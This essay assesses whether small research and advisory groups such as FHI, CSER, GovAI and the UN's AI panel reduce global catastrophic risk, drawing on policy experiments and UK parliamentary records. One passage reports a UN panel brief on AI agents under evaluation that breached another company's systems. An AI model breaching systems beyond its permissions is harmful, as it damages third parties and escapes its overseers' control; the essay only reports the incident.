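# Can small academic and advisory groups reduce global catastrophic risk?

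## What are these groups, and how could so few people matter?

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale. Nuclear war and severe pandemics are the standard examples. Most lists also include asteroid strikes, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and new technologies such as engineered viruses or advanced artificial intelligence (AI). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, by the Cambridge researchers Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, distinguishes the two by the chance of recovery. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild.

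Since the early 2000s, a small number of researchers, many of them philosophers and many at Oxford or Cambridge, have studied these risks as a class. They have tried to persuade governments, and more recently AI companies, to act on them. Physicists and biologists did similar work earlier on nuclear weapons and disease. A small group here, whether recent or earlier, means a handful to a few dozen experts who can influence decisions through research and advice but have no power to make them.

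### The groups and their size

A university centre is part of a university and follows its rules on hiring and money. The best-known example is the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 as a three-year project. Sandberg (2024), a long-serving member, recalls in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director in its early years. They and their colleagues nonetheless produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the COVID-19 pandemic. It closed in April 2024 after a long quarrel with its host faculty.

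An independent research institute raises its own money and chooses its own staff. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside FHI and left Oxford University in 2021. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI had 40 full-time staff, permanent and visiting, at the end of 2025 and spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice as much as in 2024.

An appointed panel is a group of experts chosen by a government, an international body or a company to advise on a set question. The United Nations now has one for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that there were more than 2,600 candidates. Unlike FHI and GovAI, this panel was asked for its opinion by governments, though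 not by all of them. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that the General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

The research field behind these bodies is small too. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) counts the documents in an open catalogue of scholarly work that mention either kind of risk by name. There were about 10 a year around 2010 and about 150 a year by 2023. The count overstates the dedicated work because it includes some false positives and many passing mentions, but it also misses research on nuclear war or epidemics that uses neither phrase. Authors in the United States and Britain account for around 60 per cent of the publications, and many of the most prolific writers work, or worked, at four organisations, including FHI.

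### Routes of influence

Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founding director, offered a simple model of how these groups' work could affect events. A chief executive, a general or a head of state makes a decision, and research helps if it has supplied what Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, calls "assets", such as technical solutions, a shared perception of the danger, or a competent adviser whom the decision-maker trusts. Dafoe guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of research on AI governance lies outside the written product, though no data support this estimate. If he is roughly right, the groups are harder to assess than they look, because papers are the part of their work that outsiders can count.

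The easiest thing a small group can do is name a problem. Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in a 2002 paper, and "global catastrophic risk" was not in general use before a 2008 book that he edited with Milan Ćirković. In December 2022 the US Congress defined both phrases in law, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. It also ordered the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of such risks and report to Congress within a year, then every ten years. When a coined phrase appears in an official text, one can try to trace it to its source, so its appearance there is decent evidence that the idea spread. It is weaker evidence that the meaning was preserved, since Congress counted only extinction as existential and left out the lost potential that Bostrom had included. Nor does it show that anyone is better prepared. Evidence of that would be new spending or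 new plans, and an official who could explain where they came from.

Direct advice means testifying to a committee, briefing a minister or sitting on a working group. Groups often list such occasions. Sandberg, for example, names eight people from FHI whom the UK parliament invited to present. An invitation proves access, but proving influence would require knowing what the officials intended beforehand and what they did afterwards. Ideally, officials with no reason to flatter anyone would also confirm that the advice made the difference.

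Experts' influence is easier to trace when they help draft the text. Markus Anderljung of GovAI served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which describes how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Readers can compare successive drafts to see when a clause was added and whether it survived lobbying. Minutes or the drafters' recollections may show who proposed it. Whether another competent drafter would have written the same thing remains a matter of judgement.

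Some groups supply people to governments and other institutions. They arrange secondments, which are temporary postings, and train fellows who then take jobs there. GovAI reports that about 60 per cent of its former fellows have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after leaving. That figure alone is weak evidence that the fellowships helped, because about 18,000 people applied for roughly 80 places in 2025, and anyone selected from so many applicants might well have found such a job anyway. A fair test would compare the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. It still wouldn't show what the fellows did in their jobs that the next candidate would not have done.

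These groups now also try to influence AI companies directly. Many leading developers have a safety framework, a written policy that ties stronger protections to stated levels of model capability or risk, and GovAI's researchers comment on these policies. A change in a policy's wording is weak evidence that this work reduces risk, because the company can later rewrite it again. It would be much stronger evidence if a company took a costly step, such as holding back a model, that it would not have taken without the policy.

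Groups also start other groups, as FHI did with GovAI. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh give a British example in which three researchers published a paper recommending a cross-party parliamentary group on future generations, then launched one in January 2018. Cause and effect are rarely this clear. But a new organisation is only a means, and if it mainly produces more organisations, its value can't be shown until someone can point to a decision that changed.

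### Reasons to expect influence, and reasons not to

The argument for expecting much from forty people is that relevant expertise is scarce. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's executive director, wrote in its annual report that the people who must make decisions about AI often lack basic information about what current systems can do and a full picture of their options. He added that expertise and staff inside the key institutions are "uncomfortably scarce". A government office with two people working on a subject has good reason to listen to an outside researcher who has spent five years on it.

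The people who make the decisions are also few. Dafoe points to the attempt in 1945 and 1946 to put nuclear weapons under international control, which depended heavily on individuals. The most serious plan would not have existed without the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. The plan failed, however, which shows that even a large contribution from a handful of people may be worth little once diplomats and generals take over.

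A small group can also matter more when hardly anyone else works on a problem, because the first competent proposal may be the only one available when a policy window opens. A policy window is a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political interest coincide. Dafoe expects any blueprint written many years ahead to fail, but thinks the work is still worth doing because the people who have tried will be able to draft a usable one when the time comes.

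This reasoning weakens as a subject becomes popular. GovAI's founders had few rivals ten years ago. With 18,000 people applying to a single institute's fellowships, the next specialist in AI governance probably adds less than the first few did. The reasoning still applies to less crowded subjects, such as how to feed people after a global disaster, where Jehn and colleagues found that a small group of authors still writes most of the papers.

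The opposing case begins with these groups' lack of bargaining power. A trade association can promise jobs or threaten a lawsuit, but a research institute has no votes or money to offer, and an official who ignores it faces no consequences, or none soon. The risks themselves add to the difficulty. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh observe that events that are very rare or have never happened leave little data and little chance to learn from past mistakes. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, whose argument Jehn and colleagues summarise, calls the result a "tragedy of the uncommons". He argues that people discount dangers nobody has lived through, that an enormous death toll moves them less than the story of one death, and that ordinary legal sanctions fail to deter. If Wiener is right, the neglect of a problem is a warning as well as an opportunity, since it may mean that nobody in power gains by addressing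 the problem. In that case, officials will ignore one more good report as they ignored the earlier ones.

Groups with official standing still face this difficulty. The UN panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Its main concern, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), is that governments need solid science to regulate AI well, but if they wait until the science is settled, it may be too late to do anything useful. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described a second problem in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, while governments need assessments that fit political realities, and bodies that fail to balance these needs lose their authority. The American vote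 against the panel is a poor political start, since so many of the leading AI companies are American.

Scarcity helps explain how a small group gets a hearing, but the group may still change nothing, partly because it lacks power. Evidence that a group was heard is therefore not enough to show whether it had any effect.

### Counterfactual impact and the four levels of result

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group. Suppose a parliamentary committee investigating laboratory safety hears four witnesses, who all propose a national register of laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. The committee quotes one of them, Dr Hill, and adopts the proposal. Hill's university can truthfully announce that Parliament cited its research and adopted its idea.

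Without Hill, however, three other witnesses would still have asked for the same thing. If each witness independently had an even chance of persuading the committee, and the idea would never have come up without a witness, four witnesses would succeed with probability 1 − (1/2)⁴, about 94 per cent, and three with probability 1 − (1/2)³, about 88 per cent. Hill's testimony would then have raised the chance of success by about six percentage points, compared with fifty if Hill had been the only witness.

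Each of the four witnesses adds about six points, which makes 25 in all, yet together they raised the chance from nothing to 94 per cent. So one group can have a small counterfactual impact even when the experts together have a large one. In real cases the probabilities are unknown, and the practical questions are who else was making the proposal, since when, and whether officials were already moving that way. Sandberg acknowledges that on many of its topics FHI "was not the only early actor", and that many outside associates did most of the work of building the field.

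Results differ in kind as well as in size, and it helps to keep four levels apart:

1. Attention: officials, executives or journalists take notice of a problem or cite the people who study it.
2. Recommendation: a body with some official standing endorses a proposal.
3. New institution or rule: someone with authority sets up an organisation, passes a law or adopts a policy.
4. Reduced risk: a catastrophe becomes less likely, or would do less harm.

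Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington recounts that an earlier advisory body to the Secretary-General recommended creating the UN panel. The General Assembly acted on that recommendation in August 2025, which took the idea from the second level to the third. The panel's own output, however, starts again near the bottom. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, presents the panel's first brief, on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The experts warned that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can keep more capable agents under control. The brief may shift opinion, but it does not oblige any government or company to act.

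The fourth level is the one that matters, but there is almost no direct evidence for it because nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe. If the risk of some disaster were 1 per cent a year, ten years would still pass without one about 90 per cent of the time. If the risk were a tenth of that, the figure would be 99 per cent, so a tenfold improvement in safety would be almost invisible over a decade. People can observe changes that plausibly affect the risk, such as warheads taken off alert, a virus stock destroyed or a dangerous model held back, but each needs its own argument before it is counted as a gain in safety. For example, a rule that nobody enforces leaves the risk unchanged, and one that drives dangerous work out of sight could raise it.

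## Does research change what officials do?

Researchers can directly measure the counterfactual impact of their advice by randomly choosing which officials hear it and comparing those officials with the rest. Few have managed this with people who hold real power. In the best attempt so far, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities through an association to which most of the country's local governments belong (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021).

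### Brazilian mayors and a reminder letter

The larger experiment began at a convention for newly elected mayors in late 2016. The team randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A local instructor handed out a short brief and described trials in which letters reminding people to pay had improved tax compliance, by 10 per cent in one Peruvian case. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls and asked whether the municipality sent such reminders.

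About 32 per cent of the municipalities in the uninvited group adopted the policy. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, or about a third. Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so an invitation raised the chance of adoption by about four points (0.38 × 10.3), which is one extra adopter for every 26 mayors invited. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of attending runs from roughly zero to 21 points, so even with 1,818 municipalities the study could barely distinguish the effect from chance.

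An adviser could easily claim too much from the same figures. Suppose the mayors who attended would otherwise have sent reminders at the same rate as the uninvited group. Then about 42 per cent of them sent reminders after the session, and about three-quarters of those (32 out of 42) would have done so anyway. The organisers could still truthfully list all the towns that sent reminders as places where the mayor heard the research and the town used the policy.

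It is less clear that the research itself made the difference. More than a year later, mayors and tax officials in the participating towns had more accurate beliefs about the letters, which suggests that they had absorbed the findings. But Hjort and colleagues concede that a recommendation with no studies behind it might have worked as well.

Their other experiment measured how much 764 officials, about half of them mayors, valued a study's result. The officials predicted how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then buy the result of a real trial with tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. Each official named the most they would pay, a computer drew a price at random, and the official bought the result at that price only if it was no higher than their bid. This gave them no reason to bid more or less than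 the result was worth to them. The average bid was 45 of the 100 tickets each official held, or about $36, based on how some participants would trade tickets for shop vouchers. That is a respectable sum for one number, though the officials were spending tickets provided by the experiment, not municipal funds.

To see how beliefs moved, the team compared them with a standard rule for combining old beliefs with new evidence, known as Bayesian updating:

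new belief = (1 − π) × old belief + π × study result

Here π is the weight on the study. It equals the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the study's estimate, so officials should change their beliefs more when they are less sure of them or when the study is more precise. On average π was about one-third, so an official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and learned of a trial that found 0.1 would end up at about 0.3. Officials varied widely, and 28 per cent did not change their beliefs at all, although rounding in the answers may exaggerate that figure. Officials gave larger trials more weight, but less than the rule implies. If precision depends only on size, a Colombian trial with 1,420 participants should have had about 11 times as much influence as a Jamaican one with 130, but it had 1.8 times as much.

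### American cities and their own trials

The mayors were hearing about other people's trials. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) covers 73 trials that 30 US cities ran themselves between 2015 and 2019, with the Behavioural Insights Team, a British-based unit that applies behavioural science to government. Each trial tested a new wording or design for a letter, email or text message, for instance to get people to pay a fine on time. The cities went on to use the tested version after only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27 per cent, even though the changes were cheap, city staff had helped to design them, and the lawyers had already approved them.

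| Feature of the trial | Share of trials whose message the city adopted |
|---|---|
| Tested message did worse than the alternative | 25% |
| Did better, but not significantly | 25% |
| Did significantly better | 30% |
| City's original contact had left | 19% |
| Original contact still there | 33% |
| City had not sent such a message before | 12% (6 of 52) |
| City already sent such a message | 67% (14 of 21) |

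The strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference to whether a city adopted the findings. The adoption rate was 55 percentage points higher when the city already had a letter to change. DellaVigna and colleagues had asked 118 forecasters, mostly researchers and people who work in government or behavioural units, to predict this gap, and their average prediction was 11 points.

The researchers attribute the gap to organisational inertia. If a department sends a letter every year, someone already has the job of sending it, and improving the text takes an afternoon. When a message is created only for a trial, no one has the job of sending it after the trial ends. In every case where a city didn't adopt a new message, it sent nothing. The cost of paper and postage doesn't explain the gap, because it was just as wide for emails. Differences between cities don't explain it either,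 because it persisted when trials in the same city were compared. Evidence did seem to affect adoption where a routine already existed. Among the 21 trials that altered an existing message, adoption was 45 per cent without a significant result and 90 per cent with one, though 21 trials is a small sample.

The researchers also asked city officials what would help them to adopt a successful message. Out of seven options, the officials ranked a decision-maker who treats it as a priority first, and stronger evidence and reminders last. This contrasts with the standard review of the subject, by Kathryn Oliver and colleagues in 2014, which covered 145 studies of what helps or hinders policymakers' use of evidence. The most common complaints in that review were that good, relevant research was hard to get and arrived too late. Most of those studies recorded what people believed about barriers, and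 the forecasters' poor guesses are a reason to trust such beliefs less than records of what officials did. Access clearly matters sometimes, as it did for some Brazilian mayors, but the American officials already had the results, and this was seldom enough to make them adopt a successful message.

### Whom and what officials believe

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) asked similar questions of 400 people, most of them at workshops or offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Each person estimated how likely the different possible effects of a programme were, saw new results, and then estimated again. Before seeing the results, the policymakers expected the programmes to work better than the researchers did and were more confident in their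 estimates, though they said they knew the programmes less well.

All three groups shared two biases. They changed their estimates more when results were better than expected than when results were equally far below expectations, and they paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was. Together, these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than the Bayesian rule would give, with a margin of error 31 per cent too narrow. Both studies found the second bias, but Hjort and colleagues looked for the first among the Brazilian officials and did not find it, so the evidence for it is weaker. Neglect of uncertainty could both help and hinder people who work on catastrophic risk, because an official may take a rough guess about an unprecedented danger about as seriously as a careful estimate.

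Who delivers the evidence also matters. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked policymakers to choose between described programmes. The policymakers would accept an effect on school enrolment 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. Most such programmes raise enrolment by less than that. They would give up slightly more, 6.4 points, for a formal evaluation from their own country. In Nakajima (2021), officials in American state and local education agencies likewise preferred large studies from places like their own, but they showed no preference for experiments over other designs. The Brazilian officials, by contrast, did not care whether a trial came from Colombia or Michigan. Nobody can offer a local trial of a measure against human extinction, so a group in this field depends more on being the trusted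 expert. These were hypothetical choices, however, and the American cities show that officials can favour a measure without changing their practice.

### Three accounts of slower influence

All these experiments test whether one body of evidence changes one decision within a few years. Three older accounts of policymaking suggest that research often influences policy more slowly and less directly.

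Carol Weiss, a sociologist who studied how American officials use social science, listed several meanings of "using" research in a 1979 article. She thought the most common was "enlightenment", in which ideas from research gradually enter officials' thinking over years, through advisers, journalists and conferences, until a new sort of problem seems obvious. The officials can rarely name a study that persuaded them. Weiss did not think this was always healthy, because no one checks the ideas that reach officials this way, and mistaken or outdated findings spread as easily as sound ones.

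If Weiss is right, a small group should influence vocabulary and what officials take for granted, perhaps a decade or two later. A US law defined existential risk twenty years after Bostrom's paper on it, which fits this account well, but so does almost anything, and a group with no influence could tell the same story about itself. The American study offers slightly stronger evidence. After 22 per cent of the trials, staff mentioned that the city had reused the idea elsewhere or had begun running its own trials, and they mentioned this more often when the original result was statistically significant. That looks like enlightenment on a small scale, though it rests on what staff happened to mention.

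The political scientist John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on interviews in Washington about health and transport policy. He described three streams that run mostly independently: the problems that worry officials, the proposals specialists circulate and refine, and politics, meaning elections, changes of government and the public mood. The streams meet in a policy window, often after a disaster or a change of administration. Someone has to use the window to attach a proposal to the problem, and Kingdon called people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They usually succeed with an idea that specialists have been discussing for years.

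If this is right, a small group would have nothing to show for long stretches and then a great deal in a few months, as may have happened in California after its governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. The group can prepare for a policy window, as Dafoe recommends, but can't open one. Five years without visible results are therefore not enough reason to dismiss a group, nor does a group deserve credit for a change that a crisis had made nearly certain.

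In 1992 Peter Haas, a political scientist who had studied Mediterranean cooperation against pollution, described epistemic communities, which are networks of recognised experts whom officials consult on technical matters. Their members share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a practical aim. Governments turn to them when they are unsure where their own interests lie, especially after a shock. The experts' influence lasts if they move into ministries and international secretariats. Protection of the ozone layer is a familiar example, and scholars have also applied the idea to Cold War arms-control experts.

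In Haas's account, a group's size matters less than whether its members agree with other experts and hold official posts. A dozen researchers may be very influential if they voice a consensus, but they would struggle as one side in a public dispute. Prominent scientists disagree openly about how dangerous AI is, so Haas's account predicts that experts will have less influence over AI policy than atmospheric chemists had over the ozone treaties. It also predicts that secondments and government jobs will influence officials more than reports will.

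The three accounts overlap, but the dates of policy changes and the careers of experts can help to tell them apart. Kingdon's account is better supported if changes cluster after crises, and Haas's if they come after experts take office. Weiss's account is the hardest to test and tends to be the explanation left when the other two don't fit.

### What officials say about catastrophic risk

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people whose work covered the governance of AI or biotechnology. The interviews took place between late 2019 and 2020. Some interviewees were civil servants working for the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others came from civil society groups and private companies. The researchers found them through trusted contacts and further introductions, which gave them access to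 very senior people but probably also favoured those already willing to discuss the subject. The interviews can show what some insiders think, but there were too few to show how common those views are.

Nathan and Hyams sorted the answers into four themes:

- **Scepticism.** Interviewees thought existing arrangements inadequate and expected governments to act only after a disaster. One epidemiologist predicted in late 2019 that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only when it was too late, much as the United States had rethought its security after September 2001.
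- **Realism.** They stressed rivalry between states, competition for budgets and sheer lack of time. One compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs.
- **Influence.** They nonetheless believed that individuals could achieve a good deal, mostly through wording and early conversations.
- **Governance outside government.** Several placed more hope in research funders, professional codes, investors and insurers than in ministries. New institutions such as commissioners for future generations, which scholars often propose, did not come up unprompted.

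The interviewees gave practical advice on getting officials to listen. A UN specialist in health security recommended speaking the listener's language, because a finance ministry has no standard definition of "preparedness" and will ask what return the money brings. Another interviewee thought that talk of global catastrophic risk frightens senior leaders and that "tail end risk mitigation" fits better with ideas they already use. One who had left government for campaigning hoped that within a few years they could say "global catastrophic risk" to a general without being taken for a "doomsday prepper". An AI policymaker found it hard to have a meaningful conversation in very general terms. Several said that articles by well-known figures such as Henry Kissinger carry weight, but these are hard for a research group to arrange.

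They disagreed about timing. Some expected governments to listen when a crisis came. A former senior UN figure preferred to start early, while the terms of a debate are still unsettled, because it is rarely possible to make a difference after political positions have hardened. Both could be right if early work provides the language that governments use once a crisis has their attention, which would combine Weiss's account with Kingdon's.

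The most concrete success in the interviews is modest. A person who works to influence US legislators described persuading a senior aide to a member of Congress that some aspects of catastrophic risk deserved more attention. By this account, the member did not care much about the issue, but the aide changed a small piece of wording in a directive, and a significant sum went to research on ethics as a result. This is one person's story about their own achievement, with no independent check. As in the American cities, the change went into a document that was going to exist anyway.

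### How far the experiments carry over

Officials can adopt a reminder letter more easily than a typical proposal on catastrophic risk. The letter costs little more than the postage, and several trials have shown that it works. A mayor can order it without asking anybody, and the money arrives before the next election. A typical proposal on catastrophic risk would require companies that make DNA to order to check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. This rule puts costs on firms, and no trial can show that it prevents a pandemic. One of the people Nathan and Hyams interviewed pointed out that rules in one country may push businesses to another, so a single government can't settle the matter. Ministers also get no credit if the rule works, because nobody sees the pandemic it prevented.

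The 10-point gain in Brazil is therefore better read as a generous upper limit than as the typical effect of briefing officials about catastrophes. The mayors had also told the researchers beforehand that they wanted more revenue, and the invitation came from an organisation they trusted. A group raising a problem that an official has never worried about has a harder task.

The finding about inertia probably carries over better, and may hold more strongly for expensive measures. It suggests that a small group will do better by asking officials to add a risk to a register they already revise, or a condition to a grant they already award, than by asking for a new agency. But groups may come to favour changes that are easy to add, whether or not they reduce the risk.

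Evidence played only a weak role in what the American cities adopted, so people who can never run a trial of their proposals may be hurt less by the lack of one than they fear. But the cities adopted messages that had done worse than the alternative about as often as ones that had done a little better. That hardly matters for a letter about parking fines. But an official who adopts bad advice on dangerous pathogens as readily as good advice could make a catastrophe more likely, so the value of a group's access to officials depends on its judgement.

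Nathan and Hyams distinguish two kinds of neglected risk, which helps show when information alone might be enough. Some risks are neglected almost by accident, because overstretched officials have no category for them and no department is responsible for them. A well-placed briefing can help with these, and the Brazilian result gives some reason for optimism. Other risks persist because a government that acted on them would lose voters or an advantage over its rivals. The interviewees already knew the arguments about those risks, and none of the experiments tested whether another briefing would influence anyone.

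Inviting 881 mayors led, on the central estimate, to about 34 more towns sending reminders than would have otherwise. A small effect can be detected across that many towns, but a group that advises one national government on one law has only one chance to influence a decision. If its advice raised the probability of adoption by four percentage points, the effort might still be worthwhile given the stakes, provided the law works, but no one could detect the effect from that government's decision alone.

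## What did the Oxford and Cambridge centres change in government?

No one can observe how British politics would have gone without FHI, so the evidence of what it changed comes from documents, many of them written by the people claiming credit. Some of their claims are specific enough to check against Parliament's records.

Three people founded FHI's Cambridge counterpart, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), in November 2012: the philosopher Huw Price, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who sits in the House of Lords. CSER's first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been FHI's administrator, and Sandberg calls FHI and CSER "sibling institutes". The two centres sometimes advised officials together, so it is harder to say which deserves credit for what.

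### How a university writes an impact case study

The UK grades its universities' research every six or seven years in the Research Excellence Framework (REF), and the grades help determine how much public money each university gets. Since 2014, part of the grade has depended on effects outside academia (a quarter of it in 2021). Departments describe these effects in impact case studies, their own accounts of what their research changed. The 2021 form allowed about 100 words for a summary, 500 for the research and 750 for its effects, plus up to ten sources to back the claims.

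This favours success at every step, though none of it is dishonest. No department will choose a case in which ministers ignored its advice. In 750 words, it has little reason to mention other people who were proposing the same thing. Supporting statements often come from partners, who like the researchers and may hope to work with them again. The official definition of impact also covers almost any effect on society, so a department can earn marks without showing that its work changed anyone's decision.

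The University of Oxford submitted the first case study on FHI's work, *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, to the 2014 exercise. It mostly lists Bostrom's advisory roles, lectures and interviews, and includes the fact that 1.2 million people read a BBC article in one day. As evidence of influence on a US presidential commission on bioethics, Oxford reported that the commission received a report from a meeting Bostrom had advised, cited him several times, and called its own day "rich in input". This shows only that his work had the commission's attention. The best evidence that anyone valued his advice is that Amlin, an insurance company, later put £900,000 into joint research with FHI.

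The universities made bolder and more checkable claims for the 2021 exercise. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* makes the claims about CSER, and the University of Oxford's *AI* makes those about FHI. (A public Cambridge web page, *Existential risk*, repeats the claims about CSER without the evidence.) The table adds three later claims, from Sandberg and from the staff of a parliamentary group that CSER helped to start. Its last column gives the highest level of result that each matter reached, regardless of who deserves the credit.

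| Claim | Evidence offered | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| FHI testimony informed a call for a standing AI commission (2016) | Paragraphs in the committee's report | Recommendation |
| FHI evidence informed Lords proposals on AI research (2018) | Paragraphs in the committee's report | Recommendation |
| CSER created a parliamentary group on future generations (2017) | Statement by the group's coordinator | Attention |
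| CSER inspired a Future Generations Bill (2019) | Statement by the bill's sponsor | Recommendation |
| CSER had "significant influence" on the EU's White Paper on AI (2020) | Copy of CSER's own advice | None shown |
| CSER inspired Finland to commission a report (2017) | Statement by a Finnish professor | Attention |
| The Prime Minister quoted FHI's Toby Ord at the UN (2021) | The speech | Attention |
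| The *Future Proof* report fed into the UK's resilience strategy (2021) | A minister's speech | Attention |
| The parliamentary group's paper led to a review of national risk assessment (2021) | An email and a letter from officials | New policy |

### FHI's evidence to committees

A select committee is a panel of MPs or peers that takes evidence on a subject and publishes recommendations. The government is expected to reply but can reject the recommendations. Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI testified to a select committee in March 2016. That October, the committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to set out principles for the technology and advise on regulation. Oxford claims that the testimony "informed" this recommendation.

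The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* partly supports this. The MPs quoted Cotton-Barratt on Britain's intellectual leadership in the field. They also credited FHI and CSER with suggesting, in a joint written submission, a commission like the one Baroness Warnock led on the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. This is better evidence than a testimonial because the committee named its sources in public and had no reason to flatter them.

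In the next sentence, however, the MPs mentioned a similar proposal from Nesta, an innovation foundation, whose chief executive had published it a month before Cotton-Barratt testified. They also had their own model in the Council of Data Ethics, which they had requested in an earlier report and which the government was already setting up at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. According to WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot*, the MPs wanted the AI commission to sit there too. Given these similar proposals, the committee could easily have arrived at the idea without FHI.

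The government replied to the MPs on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. Three days later the British Academy (2017) published a response from two senior academics, who welcomed a "signal" that ministers would draw on expertise in regulating AI. This was much vaguer than a new commission. By the following year, ministers expected a new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise them on the ethics of data and AI, according to WiredGov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report*. Its role overlapped with that of the commission the MPs had requested, but it was a different body. CSER's researchers have since cited the centre's creation as an example of what research advice can achieve, without explaining what CSER did to bring it about.

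Oxford's claim about the House of Lords is weaker. Bostrom testified to the Lords' AI committee in October 2017, and FHI sent written evidence. The committee's April 2018 report recommended that funding for PhD places in AI be "further expanded" and that applicants for research grants show awareness of how others might misuse their work. Only the second recommendation has much to do with FHI's concerns. Almost any university witness would have supported the first, and the word "further" suggests that expansion had already begun. If more trained researchers make AI advance faster, the expansion might even increase the danger Bostrom came to warn about. The UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* dates the official reply to June 2018. Ministers acknowledged the risks of AI in general terms and proposed to involve the Law Commission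 on questions of liability.

Oxford also cites an all-party parliamentary group on AI, an informal club of MPs and peers with no official status. The group quoted Allan Dafoe, then at FHI, as saying that AI is both a national and an international issue, and recommended treating it as both. Dafoe clearly influenced the text, but the point is so uncontroversial that little would have changed without him.

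### The parliamentary group and the bill

Cambridge's best-known claim to have influenced government concerns the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave the group as an example of researchers acting on their own paper, *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (2018), which argued that short-term politics leaves people not yet born under-represented. CSER (2018) credited Cambridge students with setting up the group in October 2017, after a research project on how other countries represent future generations. The University of Cambridge later credited CSER's researchers with creating it, when it sought credit for the work in an assessment. The two accounts overlap, because Natalie Jones, who co-wrote the paper, was both a PhD student and a CSER affiliate, and CSER supported the group from the start.

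The evidence that the group would not exist without CSER's research is a statement from the group's coordinator, and CSER had hosted the group's secretariat. The statement is probably true, since no one else seems to have been proposing such a group. But starting a group is not very hard, so what matters is what it did next. *All Party Parliamentary Groups*, a list of active groups on Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks Parliament's work, includes one for bus manufacturing and another for fairgrounds and circuses.

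Most of what outsiders know about the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations comes from its staff. Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, recorded 108 members by June 2021, up from 23 in March 2019. Over 13 months, the group had cost £63,500 to run and employed the equivalent of 1.7 people. In *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (2025), published under the username weeatquince, Sam Hilton wrote that by early 2024 the group depended on one employee, who had to leave for a family emergency. There was no money for a replacement, and the group lost its registration that March. It was back by November 2025, and Parallel Parliament's 2026 list of active groups has an entry with the group's founding date and the same purpose as its *Aims*. The group's main inquiry, on long-term thinking in policy, heard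 from former heads of the civil service and a Nobel laureate, but the group never published the results.

The group's most visible cause was a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, sponsored by Lord Bird, founder of the magazine *The Big Issue*. The first version (UK Parliament, 2019) would have required public bodies to publish assessments of how their decisions affect future generations, with a commissioner to oversee them. Cambridge reports that CSER's researchers advised on the drafting, and that Lord Bird confirmed neither his campaign nor the bill would exist without the centre.

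Lord Bird gave the Lords a rather different account of the bill's origins. In Hansard's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* (2022), the official record of the debate, he said it had started "very much as an imitation" of a Welsh law, and linked it to his wish to prevent poverty. He thanked the parliamentary group, a steering committee and his own office, but didn't mention CSER. Both accounts could be true, because he became the group's co-chair in February 2019, visited CSER in March and introduced the bill in October. CSER may well have helped to start the campaign even though Wales supplied the model. But the Welsh act had been in force since 2016, and any peer could have copied it without CSER's help.

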